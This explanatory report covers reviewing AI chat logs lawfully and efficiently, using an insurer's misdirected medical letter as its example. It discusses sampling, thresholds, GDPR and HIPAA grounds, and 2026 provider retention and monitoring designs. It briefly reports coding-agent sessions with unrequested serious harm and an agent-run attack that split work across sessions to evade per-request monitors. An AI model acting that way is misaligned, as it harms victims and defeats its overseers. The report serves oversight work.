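The weighted estimate is about 122 violations. If the insurer had applied the unweighted rate of 10 in 3,500 to the whole log, it would have estimated 2,857. The estimate of 122 is still uncertain, because the largest group could contain as many as about 1,900 violations even though none were found in the 1,500 records read from it.

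Risk-weighted sampling gives each record its own chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains how Pinterest uses it to measure how often people see content that breaks its rules. An item's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score, and a small minimum ensures that even the safest-looking items can be selected.

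The weighting reverses this imbalance afterwards. If a record had a 1 in 10 chance of selection, it counts as 10 records, and if it had a 1 in 1,000 chance, it counts as 1,000. For a log in which every conversation counts once, the estimated prevalence is:

estimated prevalence = (sum of 1 ÷ pᵢ over the violations found) ÷ (sum of 1 ÷ pᵢ over all records read)

Here pᵢ is the probability that record i is sampled. The risk score affects only which records people read, so a bad score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. An organisation that doesn't save these probabilities when it draws the sample can't calculate the estimate properly later.

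When the weights are very uneven, much of the reading adds little to the estimate. Dobi and colleagues track this with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If 99 records have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 99, the effective sample size is only about 4, because the reviewers' decision on that one record largely determines the result.

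Pinterest has a language model label the sampled items, which it says costs less than a tenth as much as human review. This works poorly for very rare violations unless people check the positives. At the insurer's prevalence, a model with a false positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 90% would flag about 1,090 conversations per million, when only 100 contain violations. A standard correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, subtracts the false positive rate from the measured prevalence and divides the result by recall minus the false positive rate. This gives the right answer if the error rates are exact, but if the insurer thought the false positive rate was 0.11% when it was really 0.10%, the corrected estimate would fall below zero.

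A stratified sample is probably the best starting point for the insurer, because it is easy to explain and needs only a rough risk score. Risk-weighted sampling becomes worthwhile once the insurer has tested its scores. With either method, records with low risk scores need a real chance of selection, because unfamiliar violations often score low.

### Where to set the threshold

Most detectors give each conversation a score, and the organisation sets the threshold for flagging. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also flags more harmless conversations. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, says that any such system will have false positives. He was speaking after criticism that OpenAI had failed to tell police about a user who later carried out a mass shooting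 in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Both kinds of error can do serious harm, so the right threshold depends on how the organisation weighs them.

A simple rule is to have a person read a record when the expected benefit exceeds the cost:

p × H > T + I

Here p is the chance that the record is a real case, H is the harm that reading it would prevent, T is the cost of the reviewer's time, and I is the value placed on the intrusion. Suppose five minutes of reading costs €3 and the insurer values the intrusion at €7. If reading a real case would prevent €5,000 of harm, a person should read any record with more than a 0.2% chance of being a real case.

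The relevant chance is the chance that the flags added by a lower threshold are correct, which is usually much lower than the average for all flags. The table compares three invented settings for the insurer's detector, assuming people read every flag.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Records to read | Hours | Extra records read per extra real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 1,070 | 89 | – |
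| Middle | 90% | 0.5% | 5,090 | 424 | 201 |
| Low | 97% | 2% | 20,095 | 1,675 | 2,144 |

At €10 a record, moving from the high threshold to the middle one costs about €2,000 for each extra case found, and moving to the low one costs about €21,000. If the preventable harm is €5,000 per case, the insurer should choose the middle threshold. If the harm were €50,000, as it might be for a leak of many medical files, the low threshold would be justified. Each type of harm should therefore have its own threshold.

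Automated review can let people see more real cases without reading many more records. With the low threshold followed by the automated review described earlier, people would read about 1,090 records and see 92 real cases. With the high threshold and no automated review, they would read almost as many records and see only 70. So it often makes sense to tune the first detector to flag too much, as Anthropic did with its fast filter. The gain depends on automated review clearing most of the false alarms, so it shrinks if the review makes the same errors as the detector.

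The value placed on the intrusion is the hardest number in the rule to justify, because there is no market price for having a stranger read about your illness and the people affected don't get to choose the figure. An organisation that isn't comfortable setting a price can set a limit instead, such as no more than five harmless conversations read for each real case found. In the insurer's example, reading every flag means reading about 56 harmless conversations per real case, and automated review reduces that to about three.

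Some organisations first set a budget for how much they will review. *Escalate or Close* chooses thresholds so that 5% of harmless traffic goes on to a slower check. Software may be able to handle that volume, but the insurer's staff would have to read 50,000 harmless conversations, which would take more than 4,000 hours. A budget makes the workload predictable, but it ignores how much harm the unread records might contain. If staff can't keep up, the insurer should read the most serious flags first and record how many it left unread.

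### What the companies publish

Providers publish very little that an outsider could put into these formulas. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025. Later editions list 1.45 million for the second half (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2026) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. Anthropic reports that appeals rose from 35,000 in the first half of 2025 to 398,000 in the first half of 2026. The increase in bans could come from more users, more abuse, stricter enforcement or more false positives, and the totals don't distinguish between them. One account may also have produced many flags or none.

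OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child safety reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. Neither that page nor Anthropic's gives the number of interactions flagged or the share of flags that were wrong. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) also contain no error rates and refer readers to separate data templates.

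The closest available figures to a published precision for flags are Anthropic's, for its coding agent. A model regraded sessions that the company's safety pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Anthropic reports serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged sessions where people approved actions manually, and in 2.4% of those where a classifier approved them. These percentages exclude milder harm and harm that users requested, so the precision of the flags was probably higher. Still, serious cases seem to be a small minority even among flagged sessions.

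Published miss rates for that same classifier vary widely with the test. Anthropic reports 17% on real cases and 11% on the commands shown to its paid testers. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand account of an outside stress test that found 81% on 128 constructed scenarios. If the insurer's detector missed 81% of real cases instead of 10%, it would flag 19 of the 100, and the reviewers' workload would barely change.

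### A sample for the misdirected letter

The insurer already has a reason to read the conversation with the medical letter, so that conversation doesn't need to be selected by sampling. The insurer still has to decide how many others to read to find out whether the agent has done the same thing elsewhere.

Most of the log is irrelevant to that question. Suppose the agent sent emails in only 20,000 of the million conversations. Software can check all the recipients against the approved list without anyone reading a message. If 40 conversations involved an address that wasn't on the list, reviewers can read all 40 in a little over three hours.

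The list doesn't show letters that went to an approved address but the wrong person. To look for those, the insurer could read a random sample of 300 of the other 19,960 conversations, which would take 25 hours. If the reviewers found none, the 95% upper bound on their share would be about 1%, or 200 conversations. The insurer could reduce the reading further by using software to find emails that contain medical terms and sampling mainly from those.

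## The legal basis for opening logs that hold personal data

The insurer now has about 340 conversations for people to read: the 40 in which the agent used an unapproved address, and a random sample of 300 others. Even if the insurer has a good reason to read them, the GDPR requires it to have one of the legal grounds in Article 6 for any use of personal data, an exception under Article 9 for health and other special category data, and permission in law to handle allegations of crime. Scanning the log with software requires the same justification as having a person read it, because automated analysis is also a use of the data.

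Regulators have published little specifically about reading AI logs. The closest guidance is *How do we carry out content moderation lawfully?*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). It concerns services where users post content for each other, so it applies to AI logs only by analogy, and the ICO is reviewing it after a change in the law. *The ICO publishes long awaited content moderation guidance*, a note by the law firm Bird & Bird, points out that the guidance also applies to businesses that moderate content for reasons unconnected with Britain's Online Safety Act.

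### Who is the controller?

When the insurer's staff read its log, the insurer is the controller, because it decides why anyone reads the records. A contractor that reads them on the insurer's instructions is a processor.

The provider's role is harder to determine. It normally answers prompts and stores conversations as the insurer's processor, and Article 28 of the GDPR allows a processor to act only on the controller's documented instructions. But if the provider's staff read a flagged prompt to check whether someone broke the provider's own usage policy, the provider has chosen the purpose. Under Article 28(10), a processor that decides the purposes and means of some processing counts as a controller for it. The facts determine the role, even if the contract calls the provider a processor throughout.

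The provider can argue that abuse monitoring helps it meet a processor's duty to keep the service secure, and that the customer instructed it to monitor by accepting the terms. This is plausible when the provider is looking for someone who stole the customer's credentials, but much less so when it is investigating the customer, since few customers would instruct a supplier to gather evidence against them. The provider is probably a controller when it enforces its own rules, but this is an interpretation and a regulator could disagree.

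The providers' documents don't settle whether they act as processors or controllers when they review flagged prompts. Microsoft refers customers to a separate data protection agreement without naming its own role in the human review. Anthropic states on an undated page about data retention that it is a processor when it trains models on data that business customers have agreed to share. It also lists its own "legitimate interests" among its reasons for keeping personal data, a justification normally used by controllers. Such statements show what a company believes or wants its customers to accept, but they don't prove that the review is lawful.

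If the provider is a controller, it needs its own legal ground, Article 9 exception and notice to the people in the log. The insurer also has to justify giving it the data for human review. France's regulator, the CNIL, has said since 2022 that a processor may reuse a customer's data for its own purposes only if the customer has checked that the new purpose is compatible with the original one and has given written permission. The insurer should therefore ask about human review before it signs the contract.

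### Which ground in Article 6?

Article 6 lists six grounds: consent, contract, legal obligation, vital interests, public task and legitimate interests. The ICO considers legal obligation and legitimate interests the most likely grounds for content moderation.

Consent rarely works as a legal basis, because a service that checks everyone's content doesn't give people a free choice. If the insurer did offer a choice, the people misusing the agent would presumably refuse. No one has asked the colleague whose letter is in the log, either. The contract basis covers only what is objectively necessary to deliver the service. The vital interests basis generally covers only matters of life and death, such as a user describing a suicide attempt in progress, and the ICO doubts that anyone could use it for moderation at scale. The public task basis is mainly for bodies with official functions.

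Legal obligation is a more promising basis for opening the medical letter. According to the ICO, the organisation must identify the specific duty and the legislation behind it, and use the data no further than that duty requires. The GDPR requires controllers to keep data secure and to document the facts of any personal data breach. The insurer can't document this breach without finding out what the agent sent and to whom, so legal obligation is a reasonable ground for opening the record. It is a poor ground for the random sample, because a general duty of security doesn't clearly require anyone to read 300 ordinary conversations.

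Most routine auditing will therefore depend on legitimate interests, which is the most flexible ground and the one that requires the most explanation.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a list of recognised legitimate interests, which include detecting crime and safeguarding vulnerable people. The ICO's *What is content moderation and how does it use personal information?* confirms that the Act's data protection provisions are in force. A controller that relies on one of these interests must still show that using the data is necessary, but doesn't have to weigh its interest against those of the people affected. The list doesn't include enforcing a company's own rules, so the insurer couldn't rely on it if the agent simply made a mistake.

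### The legitimate interests test, applied to the letter

A controller must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary to achieve it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override it.

The interest has to be lawful, specific and real. "Improving AI safety" is too vague. The insurer could say that it wants to find out whether its agent sends personal data to people who shouldn't receive it, and to prevent that. The colleague benefits from that too, and the GDPR allows a controller to rely on a third party's interests as well as its own. The insurer should pass this part easily.

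The necessity test is harder to meet. The ICO says an organisation can't rely on legitimate interests if it can reasonably achieve the same result in a less intrusive way. The mail server's record can't show who chose the address, so the insurer can justify reading the user's request and the agent's steps, but not the diagnosis.

For the random sample, the insurer must explain why software couldn't find the misdirected letters and why it needs 300 conversations instead of 100. If the review finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 3% with 100 conversations and about 1% with 300. If the insurer would do the same thing with either bound, it has no good reason to read the extra 200.

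The last step is to weigh the interests against each other. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, addressed security monitoring in its 2024 draft guidelines. According to Privacy World's *Balancing the Scales* (2024), the EDPB cautioned that some security measures involve extensive analysis of what people write, and that this affects the balance.

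Several things count against opening the record that contains the letter. The letter concerns someone's health, the user may have thought the chat was private, and the colleague doesn't know it exists. But the letter has already left the company, and the colleague would be worse off if nobody looked into it. If one trained reviewer reads only the request and the email details, the insurer should pass the balancing test.

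Reviewing the 300 random conversations is harder to justify, because the users gave no cause for suspicion and get little from the review. The insurer can strengthen its case by telling users in advance that people may read a sample of conversations, and by forbidding reviewers to use what they learn for anything else. The review would probably pass with those limits, though a regulator might reasonably want the insurer to try a smaller sample first.

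The balance is harder still if the users are the insurer's employees, who depend on it for their income and can't easily use another system. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania's courts had failed to protect an employee whose employer read his messages. They had not properly examined whether he knew in advance that the employer might read the content, or whether a less intrusive method was available. The ICO's guidance on monitoring workers expects employers to use the least intrusive means and to tell staff what they monitor and why. In France, an employer normally may not read messages that an employee has marked as personal. Some countries also require employers to consult employee representatives before introducing monitoring.

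In March 2026, the EDPB (2026) published a digest of regulators' decisions on legitimate interests. Most of the controllers in those cases failed the test at the weighing stage, according to PPC Land's *EDPB's damning digest*, a trade press report. Cases that end in a regulator's decision are probably worse than average, so this isn't a failure rate for all organisations. Controllers must carry out the assessment before processing begins, so the insurer should write and date its own before a reviewer opens the first record. It also needs a way to deal with objections, because Article 21 gives people a right to object to processing based on legitimate interests.

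### Health data needs a second justification

Article 9 prohibits the use of special category data unless one of its ten exceptions applies. Legitimate interests is not among them, so an insurer that has passed all three parts of the test still needs one of those exceptions before it can read about someone's illness.

Six of the exceptions could conceivably cover a log review. The others concern matters such as medical treatment, public health, research and the internal work of religious or political bodies.

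| Exception | When it might apply | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | Users agree that reviewers may read what they write about their own health | Users can't consent for a colleague, and employees may not feel free to refuse |
| Employment and social security law | An employer must read the record to meet a duty in employment law | The duty needs a basis in law or a collective agreement, and few such duties involve chat logs |
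| Vital interests | Someone's life is in danger | It applies only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent |
| Data the person has manifestly made public | Users paste their own public post about an illness | A private chat is not public, and the colleague published nothing |
| Legal claims | The organisation faces or expects a claim about a leak or a ban | It needs a link to a particular dispute, so it is a poor fit for routine sampling |
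| Substantial public interest | EU or national law allows the use, for instance to detect unlawful acts | The conditions vary by country, and enforcing a company's own rules may not meet them |

For the medical letter, the legal claims exception is probably the strongest. The colleague could seek compensation for the leak, and the insurer can't answer that claim without knowing what happened. The exception covers the facts about the email much better than it covers the diagnosis, which is another reason not to read the letter itself.

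British law has 23 conditions for substantial public interest. The ICO mentions three that may suit content moderation: preventing or detecting unlawful acts, safeguarding children and people at risk, and meeting certain regulatory requirements. Almost all 23 require a written policy document. A British insurer could use the unlawful acts condition if it had reason to suspect a deliberate leak, but not for general quality checks.

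Some of the 300 random conversations will almost certainly mention health, but none of the exceptions fits them well. The ICO advises organisations that aren't sure whether content includes special category data to identify an exception in advance. That is sensible, but it only works where the law provides a suitable exception. A British insurer may find a condition that fits. An insurer in a country without a suitable national law would have to filter out sensitive conversations before anyone read the sample, and the filtering itself would use sensitive data.

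#### Does a stray medical letter count?

Some lawyers would say that Article 9 shouldn't apply in full to sensitive data that arrives by accident. For example, an insurer that invites questions about its policies doesn't want medical letters about third parties.

The Court of Justice has mostly interpreted Article 9 of the GDPR, the general prohibition on processing sensitive data, broadly. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it held that a single sensitive item triggers the prohibition if a company collects a mixed set of data as a whole and can't separate the items at that point. In an earlier Lithuanian case, it held that data can be sensitive even if they reveal something sensitive only indirectly. According to Pinsent Masons, the ICO similarly applies the rules on special category data when a moderator infers someone's religion from their clothing and uses that in the decision.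 By the same logic, a reviewer who guesses that a user is depressed and lets this affect the finding is using health data.

The best authority for a more lenient view is *GC and Others*, a 2019 ruling on search engines. The Court held that the prohibition applies to a search engine, but only within the limits of its responsibilities, powers and capabilities. In practice, the search engine has to check a page when someone asks it to remove a link. Europrivacy reports that the EDPB, in draft guidelines on collecting web data to train AI, suggested this reasoning may be relevant to sensitive data that a company collects incidentally. But the EDPB emphasised that there is no general exemption and each case needs its own assessment. PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026) dates the draft to 7 July 2026, with comments open until 30 October.

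A company that stores a million conversations is somewhat like a search engine, because it doesn't choose what people type. This comparison may help to justify storing the log. It works less well for human review of the letter, because the insurer knows before opening the record that it contains health data.

Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that the amended AI Act makes an exception allowing the use of special category data to detect and correct bias where this is "strictly necessary". There is no equivalent exception for reviewing logs for misuse. Companies could argue that safety is at least as important as correcting bias, but the written exception for bias makes it harder to assume an unwritten one for log review.

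The GDPR requires the insurer to investigate a leak of health data, but no exception in Article 9 plainly covers that investigation. A court would probably reconcile the two, since otherwise the most sensitive leaks would be the hardest to investigate lawfully. Until a court does so, the insurer should record which exception it relies on and show the reviewer as little of the letter as possible.

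### Allegations of crime

Article 10 of the GDPR restricts the use of data about criminal convictions and offences. An organisation needs an Article 6 ground and must also either act under the control of official authority or have permission under EU or national law. The ICO considers it unlikely that a company moderating content acts under official authority, so a British company must meet a condition in the Data Protection Act 2018. The possible conditions are the same three as for special category data.

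In Britain, the rule explicitly covers allegations as well as convictions. Elsewhere in Europe, it is less clear when a suspicion becomes data about an offence. A flag for "unusual volume of email" probably isn't data about an offence, but a note that a named user "appears to be committing fraud" may well be. An automated label such as "fraud" could raise the same problem before anyone has looked at the record.

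The insurer's reviewer doesn't yet know who chose the address, so the record should describe the event as the agent sending a document to an unapproved address. Calling it suspected data theft would be premature and could make Article 10 apply. But once the insurer is actually investigating a crime, careful wording doesn't avoid Article 10, and the insurer needs to check national law.

### What reviewers may do with what they learn

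A lawful reason to read a log doesn't permit every later use of it. Under the principle of purpose limitation, an organisation may reuse data only for a purpose compatible with the original one, unless it can rely on consent or a suitable law. Article 6(4) lists what to consider when judging compatibility, including the link between the purposes, the organisation's relationship with the people concerned, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for those people.

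Checking whether the agent works properly is closely connected to running it, so users would have little reason to be surprised by the checks if the insurer had told them about it. Using the same conversations to assess an employee's productivity would be much harder to defend. If the colleague also held a policy with the insurer, using the diagnosis to raise the premium would be indefensible. An insurer has an incentive to do this because its reviewers may see facts that its underwriters would like to know.

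Training a detector on reviewed conversations, as Anthropic may do with flagged consumer chats, is also a separate purpose from reviewing them. A company can argue that improving detection is compatible with safety review, but it still needs a legal ground for the training, and an Article 9 exception if the conversations include health data.

Under the principle of data minimisation, the data a reviewer sees must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. This applies to the number of records and to the parts of each record, so a sound statistical reason to sample 300 conversations doesn't entitle reviewers to open every attachment in them.

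### Telling users and the people they mention

Users are entitled to know about the review when the organisation collects their data. According to EM Law's (2024) summary of the ICO's expectations, the notice to users should explain why the organisation uses the data and on what legal ground, what kinds of data and decisions are involved, how long it keeps the data, who else receives the data, and how users can exercise their rights.

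The notice also affects the legitimate interests test, because people are more likely to expect a review they have been told about. The insurer should tell users that people as well as software may read their conversations, including some that haven't been flagged. A user who reads only "We may monitor chats for quality" won't learn that a stranger might read about their illness. However, a clear notice won't justify an excessive review.

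Article 14 applies instead to the colleague, whose data came from someone else. It normally gives the controller up to a month to inform the colleague. Exceptions include cases where informing people is impossible, would take disproportionate effort or would seriously undermine the purpose of the processing.

The disproportionate effort exception is convincing for the log as a whole. To notify everyone whom users have mentioned, the insurer would have to search a million conversations for names and then find those people's contact details, which would be far more intrusive than leaving the log alone. The insurer must still protect their interests, for example by publishing the information on its website. But once a reviewer has identified the colleague in a particular record, contacting them takes one email, so the insurer can't use the size of the log as a reason not to notify them. It could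 perhaps wait a few days if an early notice would let a suspect destroy evidence.

#### Giving coded records to someone else

The insurer might replace names with codes and send the records to an outside auditor, hoping that under the Banco Popular ruling the records would fall outside the GDPR for the auditor. Lewis Silkin explains that this depends on whether the recipient is independent or works as the controller's processor.

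A contractor that reviews records on the insurer's behalf is a processor, so the coded records are still personal data for the contractor. An independent auditor could be outside the GDPR if the records didn't identify anyone, but a rare combination of symptoms in a medical letter might identify someone even without the name. In either case, the insurer must tell users about the recipient.

### When the insurer needs an impact assessment

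A data protection impact assessment is a written analysis of the risks to people and the measures that reduce them. Article 35 requires one before any processing that is likely to result in a high risk. The article's examples include large-scale use of special category data and systematic evaluation of people that leads to decisions with serious effects.

European regulators use nine warning signs, and usually expect an assessment when two or more are present. The insurer's programme has at least four: systematic monitoring, sensitive data, large scale and new technology. If the users are employees, there is a fifth, because regulators consider employees vulnerable in relation to their employer. RPC's *ICO publishes guidance on content moderation* also interprets the ICO's guidance as requiring an assessment for content moderation. An organisation that scans a million conversations a month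 and has people read some of them could hardly reasonably conclude that it doesn't need an assessment.

One assessment can cover the whole review programme, so the insurer doesn't need a new one for each flag. It should describe the flags and samples, explain why less reading wouldn't be enough, identify the risks to users and third parties, and set out the safeguards. If a high risk remains despite the safeguards, the insurer must consult the regulator before starting the programme. It should update the assessment when the programme changes, for instance when the agent becomes able to send email.

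A provider that acts as a controller needs an assessment for its own review. The insurer can ask to see a summary of that assessment, but can't use it in place of the insurer's own assessment.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus could eventually make some of these questions easier. Accounts of the governments' position on the definition of personal data differ, but White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, and Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* both report that the governments kept the current definition and opposed the Commission's narrower one. The narrower definition that The Paypers described therefore looks more like the Commission's original proposal than the governments' text.

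Two other proposals matter more for log review, one of which concerns legitimate interests. The privacy campaign group noyb says in *AI* (2026) that under the governments' text companies would automatically have an overriding legitimate interest when they use personal data "in the context of AI". If noyb is right, the insurer might no longer have to show such an interest for the 300 random conversations. But noyb opposes the change and describes it in the strongest terms, and companies would still have to respect objections and put safeguards in place. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, consider a special provision unnecessary. Their *Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that companies can already rely on legitimate interests in some cases when they develop or deploy AI.

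The other proposal would add an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that is incidental to developing or operating an AI system. This could fill part of the gap, since checking an agent's log is plausibly part of operating the agent. The EDPB and EDPS welcome the aim but want a clearer scope and safeguards throughout the system's life. The Society for Computers & Law reports that the governments have added safeguards. The Commission's original text would have required a company that found such data to remove it, unless this took disproportionate effort. That rule would support deleting the medical letter from the log more clearly than reading it.

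None of this is law yet, so the insurer has to justify its review under the current rules.

### The United States

The United States, by contrast, has no general federal requirement to have a legal ground before using personal data, so whether an organisation may open the logs depends on the type of organisation, the type of data and the state.

The main federal law on health data is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers and data clearinghouses, and to the "business associates" that handle health information for them. It doesn't cover life insurers or most consumer chatbots, even when people discuss an illness with a chatbot.

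Where HIPAA applies, it is more permissive than Article 9 about whether an organisation may review a log. A health insurer can use patient information without the patient's authorisation for its "health care operations", which include auditing, compliance and detecting fraud and abuse. The main limit is the minimum necessary rule, which requires the insurer to make reasonable efforts to restrict access to what the task requires. The insurer must also identify which staff need access and to what kinds of information. A policy that let every reviewer open every full transcript would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

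If a health insurer sends patient information to an AI provider, it needs a business associate contract. The contract must set out the permitted uses, require safeguards and make subcontractors accept the same restrictions. The provider can use the information only as the contract permits, which may include its own "proper management and administration". A provider could argue that this covers checking for abuse of its service. The argument is reasonable when the information is used to protect the insurer's account, but weaker when it is used to train a general safety model. As in Europe, a signed contract doesn't show that a particular review complied with the law.

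Unlike the other state privacy laws, California's covers employees as well as consumers. It requires businesses to give notice and to use personal information only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate. People can limit some uses of their sensitive information, but not its use to detect security incidents or resist malicious and illegal actions. Reading a flagged record would often fit that exception, but reading a random sample to check quality might not.

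Other states have different rules. Virginia requires consent for sensitive data, but its law does not cover people acting as employees, and it exempts many insurers because federal financial privacy law covers them. Washington has a separate law on consumer health data that covers many companies that HIPAA does not and lets individuals sue. A provider that runs a consumer chatbot may therefore have stricter duties in Washington than in Virginia for the same conversation.

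State wiretapping laws raise a question similar to the European one about a provider's role. In *Ambriz v Google* (2025), a federal court in California allowed a claim about AI software for customer calls to proceed, partly because Google was allegedly capable of using the calls for its own purposes. Other courts have asked whether the provider actually did so. Under the *Ambriz* approach, a provider that reserves the right to read and reuse conversations faces more legal risk, even if it never reads them.

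Whether HIPAA applies to the medical letter would depend on where the user got it. If the user copied it from a claims file at a health insurer, HIPAA would apply, and its minimum necessary rule would limit what the reviewer could see. If the colleague had given it to the human resources department to explain an absence, HIPAA would not apply, because it excludes employment records that an insurer holds as an employer. Federal disability law might still require the employer to keep the letter confidential.

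## Who does the reading: the provider, the customer or an outside auditor

Once the insurer has a lawful reason to open a record, it has to choose who reads it. Its own staff can read anything in its log, and it can show records to an outside auditor. The provider's staff can read a flagged conversation only if the provider still has a copy, and some business customers have arranged for the provider not to keep one.

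### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, apart from stated exceptions, the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request, so its employees have nothing to open afterwards. Its software can still check the text while the model is answering. The arrangement limits who can read a conversation, but a record may still exist because the customer may well keep its own log.

The exceptions to zero retention depend partly on which features the customer uses. If a customer turns on prompt caching, which avoids processing the same text twice, Anthropic temporarily stores some metadata and scrambled versions of the prompts. Zero retention also doesn't cover the usage statistics that a customer can collect on Anthropic's coding tool, and it may not cover data that reach other companies' websites during a web search. OpenAI makes an exception for images that may show child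 sexual abuse.

The main weakness of zero retention is that the provider's software has to judge each request in isolation. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* includes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could come from an engineer doing ordinary work, but together they look more like preparation for an attack.

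Suppose, for illustration, that one user in 10,000 is planning an attack, and that attackers are three times as likely as other users to ask each of eight questions. After a user asks one of them, the chance that the user is an attacker is about 0.03%, far too low to justify a flag. After all eight, it is about 40% if the questions are independent evidence. The true figure would be lower, because a security engineer might ask all eight for the same innocent reason. But software that keeps no record of earlier requests can't combine the evidence, so its estimate never rises above about 0.03%.

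Real attackers divide their work like this. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations, which Anthropic documented in September. An AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next.

### June: Anthropic requires 30 days of logs

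Anthropic responded by ending zero retention for its most capable models. Since 9 June 2026, organisations that use Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 and later models of similar ability have had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. The rule did not affect people on consumer plans, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. Organisations with zero retention could still use it with other models.

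Under this rule, Anthropic holds the content, or Amazon or Google does if the customer reaches the model through their clouds. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys. When software flags a record, one of Anthropic's approved reviewers may read it.

It is less clear who can access the data when another company hosts the model. Anthropic says that data retained through Google's platform stays in Google's cloud. Google Cloud says customers must agree to share that data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Both statements can be true if Anthropic analyses the data within Google's cloud, but an insurer that needs to know who can see its conversations should ask both companies.

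Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. In a risk report quoted by Axios, it acknowledged "real risks to our business success", especially if its competitors kept zero retention, but called the logs essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. The company accepted that commercial risk, so it probably believed the logs were necessary.

That belief doesn't show that 30 days is the right period. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argued for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" without defending the 30-day figure. An attacker who waits five weeks between steps would never have two steps in the same 30-day log.

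Many customers accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models. Anthropic reports that a large company that gives a new supplier access to sensitive data has to notify its own customers, change contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Banks, law firms and drug companies also have to control which individuals see certain information.

### August: OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing

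OpenAI took the opposite position to Anthropic on 19 August, when it promised to continue offering zero retention and previewed Private Safety Processing, the system that looks for patterns without showing the content to its staff. The Wall Street Journal saw this as an attempt to win over customers unhappy with Anthropic's rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. That motive is plausible, but it doesn't affect whether the system works.

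Anthropic and OpenAI agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether the provider's employees ever need to see what a suspicious user wrote. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reports the view of Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold only the alert.

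With zero retention, the content stays on systems that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the content on its own systems, encrypted with keys that the customer holds and OpenAI's staff do not.

OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert, but OpenAI can use these to decide whether to take action against the customer. This makes false alarms a serious problem. If its alerts were about as precise as the insurer's flags after automated review, roughly three in four would be wrong, and nobody at OpenAI could read the conversations to find out which. A customer that wants to appeal can choose to send OpenAI the relevant content, though a company about to lose a product it depends on may feel it has little choice.

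The preview left out most of the technical detail. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had said little about how the system would work or handle false positives. Gogia thought the design was feasible but hard to verify. He also pointed out that a system can detect behaviour over time only if it retains some information, so customers need to know what it retains, where and for how long.

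OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September. The Next Web considered it important because, until it appeared, outsiders could not check the claim that software could trace patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading the conversations. Two reports from late November, *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) and IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, discuss the system without mentioning a white paper. OpenAI may have given one to customers privately, but there is no good evidence that it published one.

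### September: Anthropic gives the logs back

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September and opened a public beta on 23 November. The change moved the company much closer to OpenAI's position. Metz explains in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers of the Mythos and Fable models must still keep prompts and answers for 30 days, but can now keep them in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys.

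"Zero retention" now means that Anthropic and its cloud partners keep no copy once the data reach the customer's storage, but the customer has to keep 30 days of conversations that it might otherwise have deleted. Anything private that a user typed is still in a log, and people may still read it, but those people now work for the company that runs the chatbot, which may be the user's own employer.

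Anthropic's monitoring software runs occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. When it finds a worrying pattern, it creates a report that Anthropic calls a Safety Case. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the report gives the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged conversations. It contains no prompts or answers, so the customer's security team has to look up the conversations in its own storage, read them and report back to Anthropic.

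Anthropic receives an alert and some metadata but can't open the conversations. If the customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's platform, the cloud company runs the safeguards inside its own environment. The insurer might therefore rely on Anthropic for the detection method and on Amazon to run it, then judge the resulting alert itself.

In September, Anthropic described customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review as separate options. A customer that wants to keep Anthropic's staff from reading its conversations should check that its setup includes fully automated review, since customer-owned storage alone may not be enough.

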